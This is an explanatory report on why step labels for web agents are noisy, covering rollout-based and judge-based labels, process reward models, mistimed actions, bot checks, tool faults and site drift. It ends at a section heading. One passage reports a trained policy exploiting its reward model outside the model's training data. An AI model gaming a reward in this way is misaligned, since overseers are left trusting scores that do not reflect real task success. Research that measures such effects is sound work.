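# Step-label noise from changing and unpredictable web environments

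## What a step label for a web agent is and how it is made

A web agent is a language model that carries out a task on websites one step at a time, by clicking, typing and scrolling, or by calling tools. A step label is a score, or a simple "good" or "bad", given to one action in one run. Developers can train the agent on these labels directly, or use them to train a second model, called a process reward model, which then scores steps that nobody has labelled.

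Steps are hard to label correctly because the same action on a website can have different results at different times. A sensible click can fail because the last room sold out a minute earlier, and a careless one can succeed because the site happened to load slowly. The label may then reflect luck rather than the quality of the step. Step-label noise is the difference between the label a step received and the label it should have received. Determining which label it should have received requires some definitions.

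### One booking, step by step

Suppose a user asks an agent to book a double room in Lisbon for two nights in May, with free cancellation. The agent opens a booking site and receives the first page as a screenshot, an accessibility tree (a text outline of the page's buttons, links and fields), or both. It types the city and the dates and presses the search button. The site returns a list of hotels. The agent ticks the filter for free cancellation, the list reloads, and the agent opens a hotel, picks a room, enters the guest's name and confirms. No one checks whether the booking is right until the agent has confirmed it.

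On some test sites, that check is a short program that inspects the site's final state. Elsewhere, developers use another model. *OpenWebRL* (2026), a training method for agents that work from screenshots, uses GPT-4.1 to decide whether the agent completed the task, based on the instruction, the agent's final response, recent screenshots and the history of the run. A run gets a positive reward if it passes this check and follows the required format, a negative one if it ends in repeated format errors, and zero otherwise. Because the whole run gets a single reward, if the booking fails after perhaps eight actions, the developer can't tell from the zero which action caused the failure.

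### States, observations and chance

OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening chapter of an introduction to reinforcement learning (the study of learning by trial and error), defines a state as a complete description of the world and an observation as a partial one. For the booking, the state includes the page, the number of rooms left, the prices on the server and whatever the site has stored about the session. The agent observes only the page. The rest is hidden state, meaning facts that affect the result but do not appear on the page.

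An action is something the agent does, such as clicking a particular button. The transition probability $P(s' \mid s, a)$ is the chance that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. The reward is the number the final check returns, usually 1 or 0. The policy $\pi$ is the agent's rule for choosing actions, and it may itself be random, since language models normally sample their output.

Together these make a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the standard formal model of a web task. In *AMBER* (2026), a method for training agents on long tasks, $P$ stands for the dynamics of the website and the browser. The policy acts on the full history of observations and actions because the current page alone reveals too little. *WebGym* (2026) formalizes this with a belief, a probability distribution over the states the agent might be in, which the agent updates from past actions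 and observations.

*World-Model-Augmented Web Agents with Action Correction* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives three reasons for the model: a page's underlying state is only partly visible, web interactions are random, and tasks require many dependent decisions. *STRUCTUREDAGENT* (2026) likewise calls web tasks "inherently stochastic" because pages change both unpredictably and in response to the agent.

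*WebChoreArena* (2025), a benchmark of tedious web tasks, leaves out the randomness and defines the transition as a fixed function, so the same action in the same state always has the same result. This may be close to true for a test site that resets between runs. One could also defend it for a live site by counting every other guest's unfinished booking as part of the state, but the agent can't see those bookings, so the outcome is still random from its point of view.

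The formula for the probability of a whole run, $\tau$, separates the two sources of chance:

$$P(\tau \mid \pi) = \rho_0(s_0) \prod_{t=0}^{T-1} P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)\, \pi(a_t \mid s_t)$$

The factors $\pi$ are the agent's random choices. The site determines the starting state, drawn from $\rho_0$, and the transitions $P$. The environment draw is everything that the site, the tools and the grader do by chance in one run. The luck share is the fraction of the variance in reward that the environment draw explains.

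### What a label should measure

The natural target for a step label is the expected final reward after the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows its policy to the end. Reinforcement learning calls this $Q^\pi(s,a)$. The expected reward from the state before the agent has chosen anything is $V^\pi(s)$, the average of $Q$ over the actions the policy might take. The difference is the advantage:

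$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$$

All three are averages over both the environment's random outcomes and the agent's choices. With no reward until the end and no discounting, $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the average of $V^\pi(s')$ over all the next states $s'$ that the site might produce. So pressing the reserve button on the right room keeps its high $Q$ even in a run where the payment page times out. That run's zero reward is one sample, and the label should be the mean reward over all the runs that could follow the press.

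*Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (Choudhury, 2025) defines an agent's process reward model as exactly this $Q$ and points out a difference from mathematics, where the idea developed. When a model writes a proof, the next state is the old text plus the new line, whereas an agent acts on an outside world whose transitions are unknown and random.

A step can be labeled with either $Q$ or the advantage. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) argued for the advantage in *Rewarding Progress*, working on mathematics problems. In their example, one step lowers the chance of success by 0.05 from a promising position, while another raises it by 0.20 from a poor one. Ranking by $Q$ keeps the harmful step, because $Q$ reflects the quality of the starting position as well as that of the step.

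In *AgentPRM*, Xi, Liao and colleagues (2025) applied the argument to agents and trained a reward model on both quantities, which they call promise and progress. They note that web actions are seldom clearly right or wrong. An agent can undo a bad click with the back button, and an agent that has to log in before posting a comment must first leave the page where the comment goes.

Their method also contains a shortcut that matters a good deal on live sites. Xi and colleagues compute the advantage as $Q(s_t,a_t) - Q(s_{t-1},a_{t-1})$, the change in $Q$ from one step to the next. They state that this relies on deterministic transitions. Without that assumption, the difference splits in two:

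$$Q(s_t,a_t) - Q(s_{t-1},a_{t-1}) = A(s_t,a_t) + \big[V(s_t) - Q(s_{t-1},a_{t-1})\big]$$

The term in brackets is the change in the agent's prospects caused by the site's response to the previous action. It is zero on a deterministic site. On a random site, it averages to zero over many draws but can be large in any single run. Say the agent presses the reserve button, the site reports that the room has just been taken, and the agent sensibly returns to the list. The shortcut counts the loss of the room against the decision to go back.

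### Rollouts, comparisons and judges

Nobody can read $Q$ off a page, so developers estimate it. The most literal way is to start from the step in question, let an agent finish the task several times, and average the results. One such run to the end is a rollout, and the average gives a rollout-based label. Xiong, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Watch Every Step! LLM Agent Learning via Iterative Step-Level Process Refinement*, brought this method from mathematics to language-model agents. Their label for the action at step $t$ of a run with $n$ steps is

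$$r_s(s_t,a_t) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{1}{N}\displaystyle\sum_{i=1}^{N} r_o\big(u, e^{(i)}\big) & t < n \\[2mm] r_o(u, e_n) & t = n \end{cases}$$

where $u$ is the instruction, $e^{(i)}$ is the $i$-th rollout, $e_n$ is the finished run and $r_o$ is the final reward. They set $N$ to 5. A fixed scorer did the rollouts, namely a copy of the agent that had learned only from expert examples.

At each step, they compared the scores of the agent's action and the expert's. If the agent's action scored lower by more than a set margin, and its run also ended with a lower reward, they used the pair as training data. The margin was 0.01 on WebShop, a simulated shop that awards partial credit. Each score was an average of five runs, so the scorer's random sampling alone can easily produce a gap that small. The method still reached an average reward of 71.3 out of 100 on WebShop, compared with 67.4 for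 the best earlier method.

Choudhury's variant runs each task many times from the beginning, collects the runs that took the same action after the same history, and averages the results that followed. It doesn't need to restart a task from the middle.

Another approach takes less computation because it compares runs that developers have already collected. *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (Feng, Xue and colleagues, 2025) uses a group of runs that start from the same task and initial state. It finds identical pages that the agent reached more than once across these runs, called anchor states. Each action taken at an anchor state gets a return, which is the sum of rewards from that point on in its run, with later rewards counting for less. The action's label is its return minus the average return at that anchor state, optionally divided by the standard deviation of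 those returns.

In their WebShop example, two runs reach the same page of search results. One opens the second item, which is wrong, goes back, opens the first item and succeeds. The other moves on to the next page of results and fails. The first item therefore ranks highest, the second item ranks next because its success came later, and the next-page button ranks last. Each label is based on a single outcome, and the ranking would have been the same if a server error had caused the failure.

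The last kind of label, a judge-based label, comes from a language model that reads the record of the run and grades the step. The prompt determines what the judge estimates. *Boosting Virtual Agent Learning and Reasoning* (2025) uses several scales. One measures the odds of success, which is close to $Q$. Another measures helpfulness by counting steps, with no term for chance: in a five-step task, each correct step adds one fifth, while a wrong step with four more steps left scores minus one quarter.

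### Two reward models and their data

*WEB-SHEPHERD* (Kim, Chae and colleagues, 2025) presents the first process reward model made specifically for web navigation. To start its training set, the WebPRM Collection, annotators wrote tasks for 50 real websites and carried them out. Reviewers discarded about 15% of the work, including runs that nobody could reproduce, which left 851 tasks (244 easy, 426 medium and 181 hard).

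Every action in these demonstrations counts as the chosen action for its step. Kim and colleagues then sampled other actions for the same pages from several language models and kept, as rejected actions, up to five per step that their rules marked as wrong. The dataset has 9,473 chosen and 30,960 rejected actions, which together make up the "40K" in their description.

Each task also has a checklist of subgoals, which GPT-4o wrote from the instruction and the human run. For the hotel task, it might list searching the dates, filtering for free cancellation, choosing a room and completing the booking. There are about 3,600 checklists, including those for tasks from an older dataset and from a language model. Web-Shepherd learns to write such a checklist and then, at each step, to comment on the action and mark every item "Yes", "No" or "In Progress". An item's score is the probability of "Yes"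 plus half the probability of "In Progress", and the step's score is the average of the item scores.

WebArena-lite is a set of 165 tasks on controlled test sites. Success on these tasks rose from 23.64% to 34.55% when GPT-4o-mini proposed five actions at each step and the larger Web-Shepherd model picked one.

*WebArbiter* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) turns the same collection into 30,000 pairs of actions, each action with the agent's stated reason for it. In one example, the task is to find the 2026 submission page on a conference website, and the pair ranks the link "Call for Papers" above the link "About". OpenAI's o3 model wrote a reasoned comparison for 10,000 of the pairs, and the WebArbiter model learned to imitate these comparisons. It then trained on the remaining 20,000 pairs by reinforcement learning, with a reward of +1 when its verdict matched the dataset's label and −1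 when it did not.

Zhang and colleagues also released WebPRMBench, a set of 1,150 steps, each with one correct action and four wrong ones. The 7-billion-parameter version of WebArbiter ranked the correct action above all four wrong ones in 74.6% of cases on average, compared with 65.5% for GPT-5 and 43.3% for the larger Web-Shepherd. *Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* (2026) trains reward models on WebPRMBench and finds that they rank actions better when they also receive a prediction of the page each action would lead to.

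In both models' preference labels, a chosen action is one that an expert took once, in a successful run. The labels are not averages over outcomes, and the data doesn't include how often the action would work on another day.

### Errors that average out, errors that stay and labels that age

A label can be wrong through random error. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026), which deals with step-by-step solutions to problems, treats the quality of a step as a hidden probability of success, $q$, that a finite number of continuations can only estimate. With $N$ independent pass-or-fail rollouts, the standard error is $\sqrt{q(1-q)/N}$, so four times as many rollouts halve it. On the web, however, rollouts may not be independent. For example, five rollouts may hit the same outage, and averaging them does not remove its effect.

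Repetition does not remove systematic error. Kim and colleagues wanted to reject only wrong actions, but a step can have more than one valid action, such as typing straight into a search box or clicking on it first. Their rules try to catch such cases, but they say the rules cannot guarantee correctness. If the rules miss a valid action, it is mislabeled as "rejected" in every copy of the dataset, and WebArbiter's training then rewards the model for repeating the mistake.

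Running more rollouts can make a label worse. Xi and colleagues describe an earlier kind of rollout label that is 1 if any rollout succeeds and 0 otherwise. An action that leads to success one time in five has a 67% chance of getting a 1 with five independent rollouts and a 99% chance with twenty.

Other labels were correct when made but no longer are. $Q$ depends on the site's transition probabilities and the agent's policy, and either can change. Drift is lasting change in a live site over days, weeks or months. *TimeWarp* (2026), a benchmark that tests agents on several versions of a web environment, treats each version as a separate decision process. A label therefore describes the version it was made on, and more rollouts on the old site would only measure the old value more precisely.

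The agent also changes during training, and Choudhury warns that a reward model becomes less accurate as the policy moves away from the one whose rollouts trained it. In his experiments on ALFWorld, a text game of household tasks, success rose and then levelled off within each round of training. He attributes this to the policy exploiting the reward model outside the range of its training data. He began each new round with fresh rollouts from the current policy and a retrained reward model, and over three rounds success rose from 64.9% to 73.9%, 85.8% and 88.1%.

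## Why the same action gives different results from run to run

A web page keeps changing while an agent chooses its next action, so a click that was correct for the screenshot can be wrong by the time it reaches the page. Other disturbances last longer, such as a bot check that may block a site for a whole session or a redesign that changes it permanently. Averaging over rollouts evens out the label noise from a disturbance of a second or two, but not from one that lasts for hours.

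### Seconds: the page changes before the click lands

Chen and Wang (2026), in *One Step, Four Clocks*, split a single step into four events. An environment change is any change on the screen that matters to the task. An observation is the moment when a new view of the screen becomes available to the agent's software. The decision is the point after which the action can no longer change, and receipt is when the application gets the click or the typed text. They describe four ways in which a step can fail, which on the hotel site might look like this:

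- Missed: the evidence disappears before the agent observes it. A message about new cancellation terms appears for two seconds, between two screenshots.
- Stale: the agent acts on an old observation although a newer one is available. The hotel list has reloaded in a different order and the software already holds the new screenshot, but the model is still choosing its click from the old one.
- Invalidated: the action is right at the decision and wrong at receipt. Just after the agent commits to its click, a notice opens at the top of the page and pushes the reserve button down.
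- Late: the action arrives after the opportunity has closed. The site was holding the price for a minute, and the minute is over.

Response time alone doesn't explain why a click failed. In two of Chen and Wang's runs, a click on a notification arrived 400 milliseconds after the observation and failed. In one run, the notification vanished after the agent decided to click, so faster delivery would have helped. In the other, it vanished before the decision, but the latest available screenshot still showed it, so the agent needed fresher screenshots.

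Five small simulated tasks test how much timing hurts an agent's performance. The agent has to click a notification before it disappears, click a drifting balloon, type a login code before it expires, press a button that a banner may push down, or follow a trading signal that may reverse. Each task runs under three conditions. In Paused, the task does not change until the agent acts. In Replay, the agent receives the same changing views as in a live run, at the same times, but an action that was valid for the first view still counts. In Live, the task itself also changes, and an action counts only if it is valid when the task receives it. Replay and Live therefore differ only in whether the change can make the action invalid.

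One agent, which used separate models for planning and for locating targets, succeeded in 96% of Replay runs and 29% of Live runs. Chen and Wang do not name the task behind these figures, but their results for individual tasks show a similar drop. An agent built on the model Qwen3.8-27B clicked the notification in every Paused and Replay trial but in no Live trial, because it needed 5.3 seconds and the notification lasted only 4. On the balloon and trading signal tasks, its actions met the deadline, but its success still fell from 100% to 0%, and in the balloon task it clicked where the balloon had been.

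Whether it helps to take another screenshot before acting depends on how the page behaves. In Chen and Wang's tests, when a balloon drifted at 2 pixels per second, a click chosen from the first screenshot hit it in all 100 trials. Running the model again on a newer screenshot took so much longer that all 100 clicks missed. When the balloon jumped once and then stayed put, the click from the first screenshot always missed, and the click from the newer one hit 99 times. The step "take another screenshot" would therefore be labeled bad on the first page and good on the second. Chen and Wang got the best results by keeping the chosen action and updating only its coordinates just before the click, which succeeded in all of these trials. However, their rules for updating the coordinates are specific to each task.

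With a fixed model and a balloon moving at constant speed, the click misses every time, so a low label is correct for that agent. The label becomes noisy when the delay varies from run to run. In the same experiments, Agent S3 succeeded 88% of the time when it had 16 seconds to respond and never when it had 8. An agent close to such a threshold can pass in one run and fail in the next because the server that hosts its model was busy. The label then depends partly on that server's load and may be wrong for anyone who runs the same agent on faster hardware.

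Chen and Wang designed their tasks to change at awkward moments, so the results don't show how often this happens in ordinary use. Su, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch*, counted. They let $v(a,s)$ equal 1 if action $a$ is valid on screen $s$, and 0 otherwise. The agent chooses action $a_k$ from the observation $o_k$ and sends it at time $t_k^{\text{act}}$, when the screen is $s(t_k^{\text{act}})$. The action is stale when

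$$v(a_k, o_k) = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad v\big(a_k, s(t_k^{\text{act}})\big) = 0$$

From here on, a "stale action" is one that was valid when the agent chose it but became invalid because the screen changed. This is broader than Chen and Wang's "stale" because it also covers changes that happen after the decision but before the software sends the action.

The opposite mistake is a premature observation, which the agent takes before the page has finished changing in response to its last action. Suppose the agent presses the search button on the hotel site and takes its next screenshot while the results page is still empty. It concludes that Lisbon has no rooms and changes the dates. Both decisions were reasonable given the screenshot, but the booking is now for the wrong nights.

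Agents are prone to this because most pause for a fixed time after each action. In the official agent scripts for OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer tasks, Su and colleagues found pauses ranging from 0 to 10 seconds. Their alternative, NightWatch, places a small model between the agent and the screen. The model estimates the answers to a fixed set of questions, such as whether a dialog has appeared, whether the target of the next click is still there and whether the page has finished loading. Simple thresholds on these estimates determine whether NightWatch interrupts the agent's reasoning, discards a pending action or takes the next screenshot.

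On 100 OSWorld tasks, with the stronger of the two agents tested, the watcher reduced stale actions from 17.4% of steps to 8.3%, judging by the recorded screen changes, and premature observations from 9.6% to 2.6%. The success rate barely changed, rising from 66.3% to 68.0%, with a standard deviation of about 4 points between repeated runs. Most stale steps on these tasks apparently wasted time without making the agent fail. This is a problem for labels derived from final rewards, because a stale click in a successful run gets credit along with the clicks that worked.

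Su and colleagues also tested 49 tasks from DynaCU-Bench, where the pages change on their own. With the watcher, the stronger agent's success rate rose from 39.5% to 44.2%, but the spread between runs was 4 to 5 points, and the weaker agent stayed at 34.7%. When they rebuilt the fixed two-second pause in their own software and ran it separately, the stronger agent scored 33.3%, six points below the original version of the same scheme. The evidence that the watcher raises success is therefore much weaker than the evidence that it prevents mistimed steps. The watcher also can't help when a page changes faster than the model can answer, because every new screenshot is out of date by the time the agent acts.

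Another approach, which takes fewer resources, is to wait until the browser has stopped loading data. *WEBSERV* (Lu, Wang et al., 2025) counts the page's open network requests and returns the next observation only after a quiet period, for example 500 milliseconds. If the page doesn't fall quiet within a time limit, the software reports an explicit error, so a developer can tell a page that never finished loading from a poor choice by the agent.

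How much the wait contributes is unknown because Lu and colleagues did not test it on its own. On tasks in a test copy of GitLab, a site for managing code, GPT-4o succeeded 10.0% of the time with the original WebArena interface and 43.3% with WEBSERV. But WEBSERV also shortens the page text and marks which elements are clickable, and without those marks GPT-4o's success rate fell to 23.3%. A quiet page may also not have finished loading, since pages can pause halfway through. NightWatch's watcher learned to recognize such pauses from recordings that showed what the screen did next.

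### One session: what the site serves this time

Even with perfect timing, two runs that start a few minutes apart can receive different pages. In *DigiRL*, Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2024) trained agents to operate Android phones, including for shopping on real websites. The differences they list are pop-up advertisements, login requests, reordered search results, incompletely loaded pages and temporary limits on access. One of their tasks asks the agent to search an electronics shop for a particular headset and select the first entry. If the shop reorders its results between runs, opening the same product can be right in one run and wrong in the next.

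*RiskWebWorld* (Chen, Tao and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 1,513 tasks from the work of checking online merchants and products for fraud and other risks, often on sites that resist automated visitors. The paper groups these disturbances into three kinds. In the first, the site demands proof that the visitor is human, usually through a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to stop bots). In the second, it opens a cookie form or a request to choose a region. In the third, the content shifts because the page loads slowly or redirects the browser elsewhere.

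If a cookie form covers the reserve button, a correct click lands on the form instead. The environment draw determines whether the form appears, but what the agent does next depends on its skill. *BrowserArena*, a platform where people compare agents on the open web, collected human feedback on individual steps and found three consistent sources of failure, including CAPTCHAs and pop-up banners. Language models differed in how they handled these two. So a label should credit an agent for closing a banner and shouldn't penalize the click that the banner intercepted, but a single reward at the end of the run does neither.

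Sites cause some of the variation deliberately by running A/B tests, in which they assign visitors at random to different versions of a page and compare how each group behaves. One visitor might find the free-cancellation filter on the left of the page, while another might have to open a menu to reach it. Sites usually store the assignment in a cookie, so a fresh browser session can get a different version. The assignment is hidden state, and nothing on either page shows that another version exists.

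Sites also adapt to the visitor's location. In *WebCanvas*, Pan, Kong and colleagues (2024) ran the same GPT-3.5 agent through IP addresses in different countries. It reached 40.2% of its task milestones with a US address, 42.3% with one in Singapore, and only 23.6% with one in the United Kingdom. Its rate of complete success was 16.5% from the United States and 8.65% from the United Kingdom. The milestone rate had a standard deviation of 0.38 points over three US runs, so the agent's own randomness probably does not explain the gap of almost 17 points between the US and the UK. Pan and colleagues did not isolate the cause. But a developer who collects half of the rollouts in London and half in Virginia would mix two quite different success rates in one label.

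The process of making labels can itself trigger bot checks. *Back to Basics* (2026) tested a web agent built from reusable skills on two benchmarks of tasks on live sites, WebVoyager and Online-Mind2Web. Bot checks became more frequent as more requests came from one address. For Online-Mind2Web, the experimenters therefore allowed only one run on a site at a time and left two minutes between runs, but they still had to remove nine sites that blocked their network.

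Rollout-based labels are prone to this problem because the quickest way to collect many rollouts is to run them in parallel. On a live site, twenty simultaneous rollouts from one IP address may trigger a block when five would not. The extra rollouts then lower the success rate they are meant to estimate.

The trigger may also be a minor technical setting. *RMSWeb* (2026), a training method for web agents, evaluated its agents with a browser that identified itself as desktop Chrome. On the Cambridge Dictionary site, this alone set off the bot defences, so the 43 tasks there needed a separate run without that setting. In logs from a run that kept it, every step on the site would look like an agent failure.

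Private test sites avoid most of this. *WebForge* (Yuan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) criticizes them for being too clean, without pop-ups, cookie dialogs or network delays. Results on these sites still vary if several agents share one server, as Lu and colleagues point out. If one agent books the last room, another agent's correct click on the reserve button fails.

### Faults in tool calls

An agent that calls tools sees only the tool's response, not a web page. Kara, Faisal and Nath observe in *WAREX* that benchmarks usually run in containers or on stable networks, where sites behave predictably, while real users experience failures in the browser, on the server and in the network between them. Five faults are worth distinguishing for an agent that books hotels through tools.

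Transient errors, rate limits and outages normally produce an error message. A transient error, such as a dropped connection, disappears when the agent repeats the call. A rate limit blocks calls when too many have come from one account or address, so parallel rollouts can cause it, just as they cause bot checks. An outage makes the tool unavailable for minutes or hours. Repeating the call at once is right after a dropped connection, makes a rate limit worse and is pointless during an outage. If the message is only "request failed", the agent can't know which fault occurred, but the label for its retry depends on it.

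The other two faults look like ordinary successful responses. An out-of-date read occurs when a tool answers from a copy of the data that hasn't yet received the latest change. For example, an agent cancels a booking, requests the list of bookings and still finds the cancelled one there. Cancelling again is reasonable given that list, but it produces an error. A truncated list omits some of the results without any sign that they are missing. If a search tool returns 50 hotels out of 200, the cheapest of the 50 is the correct choice only if it is also the cheapest of the 200, which may depend on how the service sorted them that day. Neither faulty response is logged as an error, so a developer who searches the log for errors will not find them.

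The software around the agent can also hide faults. To keep one crash from stopping many parallel runs, Chen and colleagues convert certain internal errors into a signal that the action failed. The same signal covers badly formatted actions and pages the software could not parse, and three failed actions in a row end the run. This is practical for large experiments, but it removes a distinction that matters for labels, because the agent is responsible for a badly formatted action and has no control over the parser.

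### Weeks and months: drift

Bai and colleagues gave an early demonstration of drift in 2024. They trained a phone agent on data from June 1 to 3, then followed two versions of it on shopping tasks from June 7 to 11. One version stayed frozen and gradually got worse, while the other kept learning from new runs and held its level. They present the result as a curve, without figures in the text. The gap between the two versions overstates the effect of drift because the updated version also had more training. The frozen version's decline is better evidence because its policy could not change, so the decline must come from changes in the sites and apps or from chance in a short experiment. Bai and colleagues attribute it to the sites and apps.

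Over longer periods, tasks themselves stop working. Pan and colleagues tried to repeat 780 tasks from Mind2Web, a 2023 dataset recorded on real websites, on the live sites about a year after its release. They found that 96 no longer applied, which is the source of the commonly cited figure that 12% of Mind2Web tasks expired within a year. They had already excluded every task that mentioned a specific date or time, such as a flight on a given day, so the share among all tasks would presumably have been higher.

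Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) examined 650 Mind2Web tasks a year later in *An Illusion of Progress?* and found that 47% were invalid or had outdated reference paths. This is about four times the share Pan and colleagues reported, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because Pan and colleagues counted tasks that had expired completely, while Xue and colleagues also counted tasks that were still possible by a different route.

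Xue and colleagues built Online-Mind2Web as a replacement, with 300 tasks on 136 live sites, and promised to replace tasks as they expired. By October 2026, *Back to Basics* had excluded 20 of the 300. It also excluded 107 of the 643 tasks in WebVoyager, an older set covering 15 sites. *WebFovea* (2026), an agent that works from screenshots, gives a separate count for 100 public tasks from the live benchmark WebRetriever.

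| Count | Benchmark | Tasks checked | Tasks affected | What the count includes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues, 2024 | Mind2Web | 780 | 96 (12%) | Expired tasks, after excluding all dated ones |
| Xue and colleagues, 2025 | Mind2Web | 650 | 47% | Invalid tasks and outdated reference paths |
| *Back to Basics*, 2026 | WebVoyager | 643 | 107 (17%) | Outdated tasks and tasks impossible from the testers' network |
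| *Back to Basics*, 2026 | Online-Mind2Web | 300 | 20 (7%) | The same |
| *WebFovea*, 2026 | WebRetriever | 100 | 13 | Reference answers outdated or based on another definition |
| *WebFovea*, 2026 | WebRetriever | 100 | 16 | Sites unreachable from the testers' network |

The last two rows involve different kinds of failure. An outdated answer is wrong for everyone, but an unreachable site may work from another network. The WebVoyager count combines both kinds, so it can't be used as a rate of drift.

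Whether a task has expired is partly a matter of judgment. *Emergence WebVoyager* (2026), an attempt to make testing on the WebVoyager benchmark more consistent, reports that the makers of one agent, Browser Use, excluded 55 tasks as "impossible" when many were only difficult. Another company, Skyvern, rewrote tasks, for example by changing a request for a cookie recipe with a five-star rating to one with at least 4.5 stars, which is much easier to find. If developers remove hard tasks as expired, the training data loses some of the agent's real mistakes along with the failures that weren't its fault.

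Removing tasks also changes the score. The agent in *Back to Basics* succeeded on 60.3% of the full WebVoyager set and 69.2% of the set without 107 removed tasks. The automatic judge had accepted 17 runs on the removed tasks, which suggests that either some of them were still possible or the judge was wrong.

### How stored labels go out of date

A stored label depends on a recorded page, an action marked correct for that page, and often a reference answer for the whole task. Any of these can go out of date while the others remain correct.

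Suppose the hotel site moves its free-cancellation filter from the left of the page to a menu at the top. Ticking the filter is still correct, but the recorded page no longer exists, and the filter is no longer at the click location given in the label. A model trained on that label practices on a layout it will not see again, which wastes effort and may leave it poorly prepared for the new one.

Pan and colleagues saw a hint of this drift in the results of MindAct, a model trained on Mind2Web's recorded pages. On 40 tasks, MindAct chose the recorded action at 44.3% of steps, against 28.4% for GPT-4. On the live sites a year later, MindAct reached 25.5% of the milestones and GPT-4 reached 41.1%. Drift accounts for only part of this reversal, because the first test also marks valid alternative actions as wrong. To make their own labels last longer, Pan and colleagues identified milestones by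 URL where possible, because URLs often stay the same when layouts change.

Changes that leave the page looking the same but alter the right action are more dangerous. Suppose the site starts applying the free-cancellation filter by default. The box is in the same place, but clicking it now turns the filter off. A process reward model trained on the old labels will score this click highly, and little on the page indicates that the click is now wrong. The training data for Web-Shepherd has this risk because an action marked as chosen was right on a live site on the day an annotator performed it, and may not be right later.

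Reference answers can expire even when a site's layout and functions stay the same. The cheapest hotel in Lisbon, for example, can change from one month to the next. *TimeWarp* also notes that changes in the underlying data make a stored outcome unreliable as ground truth. In the 13 cases that *WebFovea* found, either the site had updated its data or the answer relied on a different definition, such as whether a gas's warming effect is measured over 20 years or 100.

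Every rollout that finds the current answer fails, because the check still uses the old one. Correct steps therefore get an average label of zero, with no variation between rollouts to suggest a mistake. If one run copies the old answer from an outdated search result, it passes, and a comparison between runs then favours the steps that led to that answer.

These parts age separately, so each needs its own test. *PersonaTrail* (2026), a benchmark for agents that adapt to a user's browsing history, checks its tasks in two stages. First, software replays the recorded actions for each task on the live site without a language model, which uses few resources. If at least three replays reach the recorded final page, the task stays. If fewer do, a capable language model tries to complete the task with the correct target spelled out. If the model succeeds, the recorded path has expired but the task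 has not. In their own set of 542 tasks, Pan and colleagues found that 7 tasks expired over three months and the recorded path changed for another 11.

Neither stage fully protects the reference answer. A replay can reach the right page after the price on it has changed, and a model that already knows the target isn't looking for a different one. *WebFovea* therefore recommends storing each reference answer with a dated screenshot of the evidence for it. When an agent's answer differs from the reference, a developer can compare the screenshot with the current page to see whether the agent made a mistake or the site changed.

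## Labels estimated by running the task onward many times

If a site fault affects one rollout out of eight, a label averaged over the rollouts changes by at most one eighth. If the fault began before the rollouts and affects all eight, the average reflects only the faulty site. The label's accuracy therefore depends on how many different conditions the rollouts covered, as well as on how many rollouts there were.

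### Separate draws and shared draws

Sakib (2026), in *Luck Is Not Skill*, splits the variance of an agent's reward $R$ into a part that the environment draw $\omega$ explains and the rest:

$$\sigma^2_{\text{env}} = \text{Var}_\omega\big(\mathbb{E}[R \mid \omega]\big), \qquad \sigma^2_{\text{rest}} = \mathbb{E}_\omega\big(\text{Var}[R \mid \omega]\big)$$

The first part is the variance of the agent's average reward across draws. The second is the average variance that remains when the draw is fixed and only the agent's sampling varies. They add up to the total variance of $R$, and the luck share $\lambda$ is the first part divided by that total. Sakib points out that the second part isn't pure skill, because it includes whether the agent happens to survive a particular fault.

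Sakib uses this split for whole runs, but it works equally well for rollouts that start from a step. If each of the $N$ rollouts meets its own draw, the rewards are independent, and the label's variance is

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{env}} + \sigma^2_{\text{rest}}}{N}$$

If all $N$ rollouts share one draw, it is

$$\sigma^2_{\text{env}} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{rest}}}{N}$$

When all $N$ rollouts share one draw of the environment, their rewards vary only through the agent's sampling, so their mean has a variance of $\sigma^2_{\text{rest}}/N$ around the average for that draw. That average varies between draws with variance $\sigma^2_{\text{env}}$, and the $N$ rollouts contain only one sample of it. Adding rollouts therefore reduces $\sigma^2_{\text{rest}}/N$ but leaves $\sigma^2_{\text{env}}$ unchanged.

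Take the press of the reserve button on the right hotel room. Suppose the booking server is healthy 80% of the time, and the press then leads to a completed booking with probability 0.8. In the other 20% the server is faulty and the probability is 0.1. The page looks the same in both conditions, so the label should average over them:

$$0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.66$$

The environment variance is $0.8 \times (0.8-0.66)^2 + 0.2 \times (0.1-0.66)^2 \approx 0.078$. The remaining variance is $0.8 \times (0.8 \times 0.2) + 0.2 \times (0.1 \times 0.9) = 0.146$. The luck share is $0.078 / (0.078 + 0.146) \approx 0.35$.

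A developer can also spread $N$ rollouts evenly over $K$ draws, which gives a variance of $\sigma^2_{\text{env}}/K + \sigma^2_{\text{rest}}/N$. For the booking, the label's standard deviation is then:

| Rollouts | Environment draws | Standard deviation of the label |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 0.17 |
| 8 | 4 | 0.19 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.24 |
| 8 | 1 | 0.31 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.28 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.05 |

Going from eight rollouts to a hundred in a single draw hardly helps. Sakib gives $N/(1+(N-1)\lambda)$ as the number of independent rollouts that $N$ rollouts in one draw are worth. Eight are worth 2.3 here, and no number can be worth more than $1/\lambda$, or 2.9, so three rollouts in three separate draws are better than a thousand in one.

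The label from a shared draw also looks more reliable than it is. In a faulty draw, perhaps one rollout in eight succeeds, so the label is 0.125. The usual standard error formula, which assumes independent rollouts, gives about 0.12. The true value of 0.66 is more than four standard errors away, but a developer who has only these eight rewards can't tell that the label is so far off.

Whether rollouts share a draw depends on which faults last. If a developer saves the browser and server in the middle of a run and starts every rollout from the copy, an outage already under way affects them all, while later dropped connections differ between them. The copied cookies also keep every rollout in the same arm of an A/B test. Fresh sessions and hours between rollouts give more separate draws, though rollouts that are weeks apart also pick up drift. (Sharing a draw can be useful when the aim is to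 compare two actions, because both then face the same conditions.)

### Training a reward model on averages

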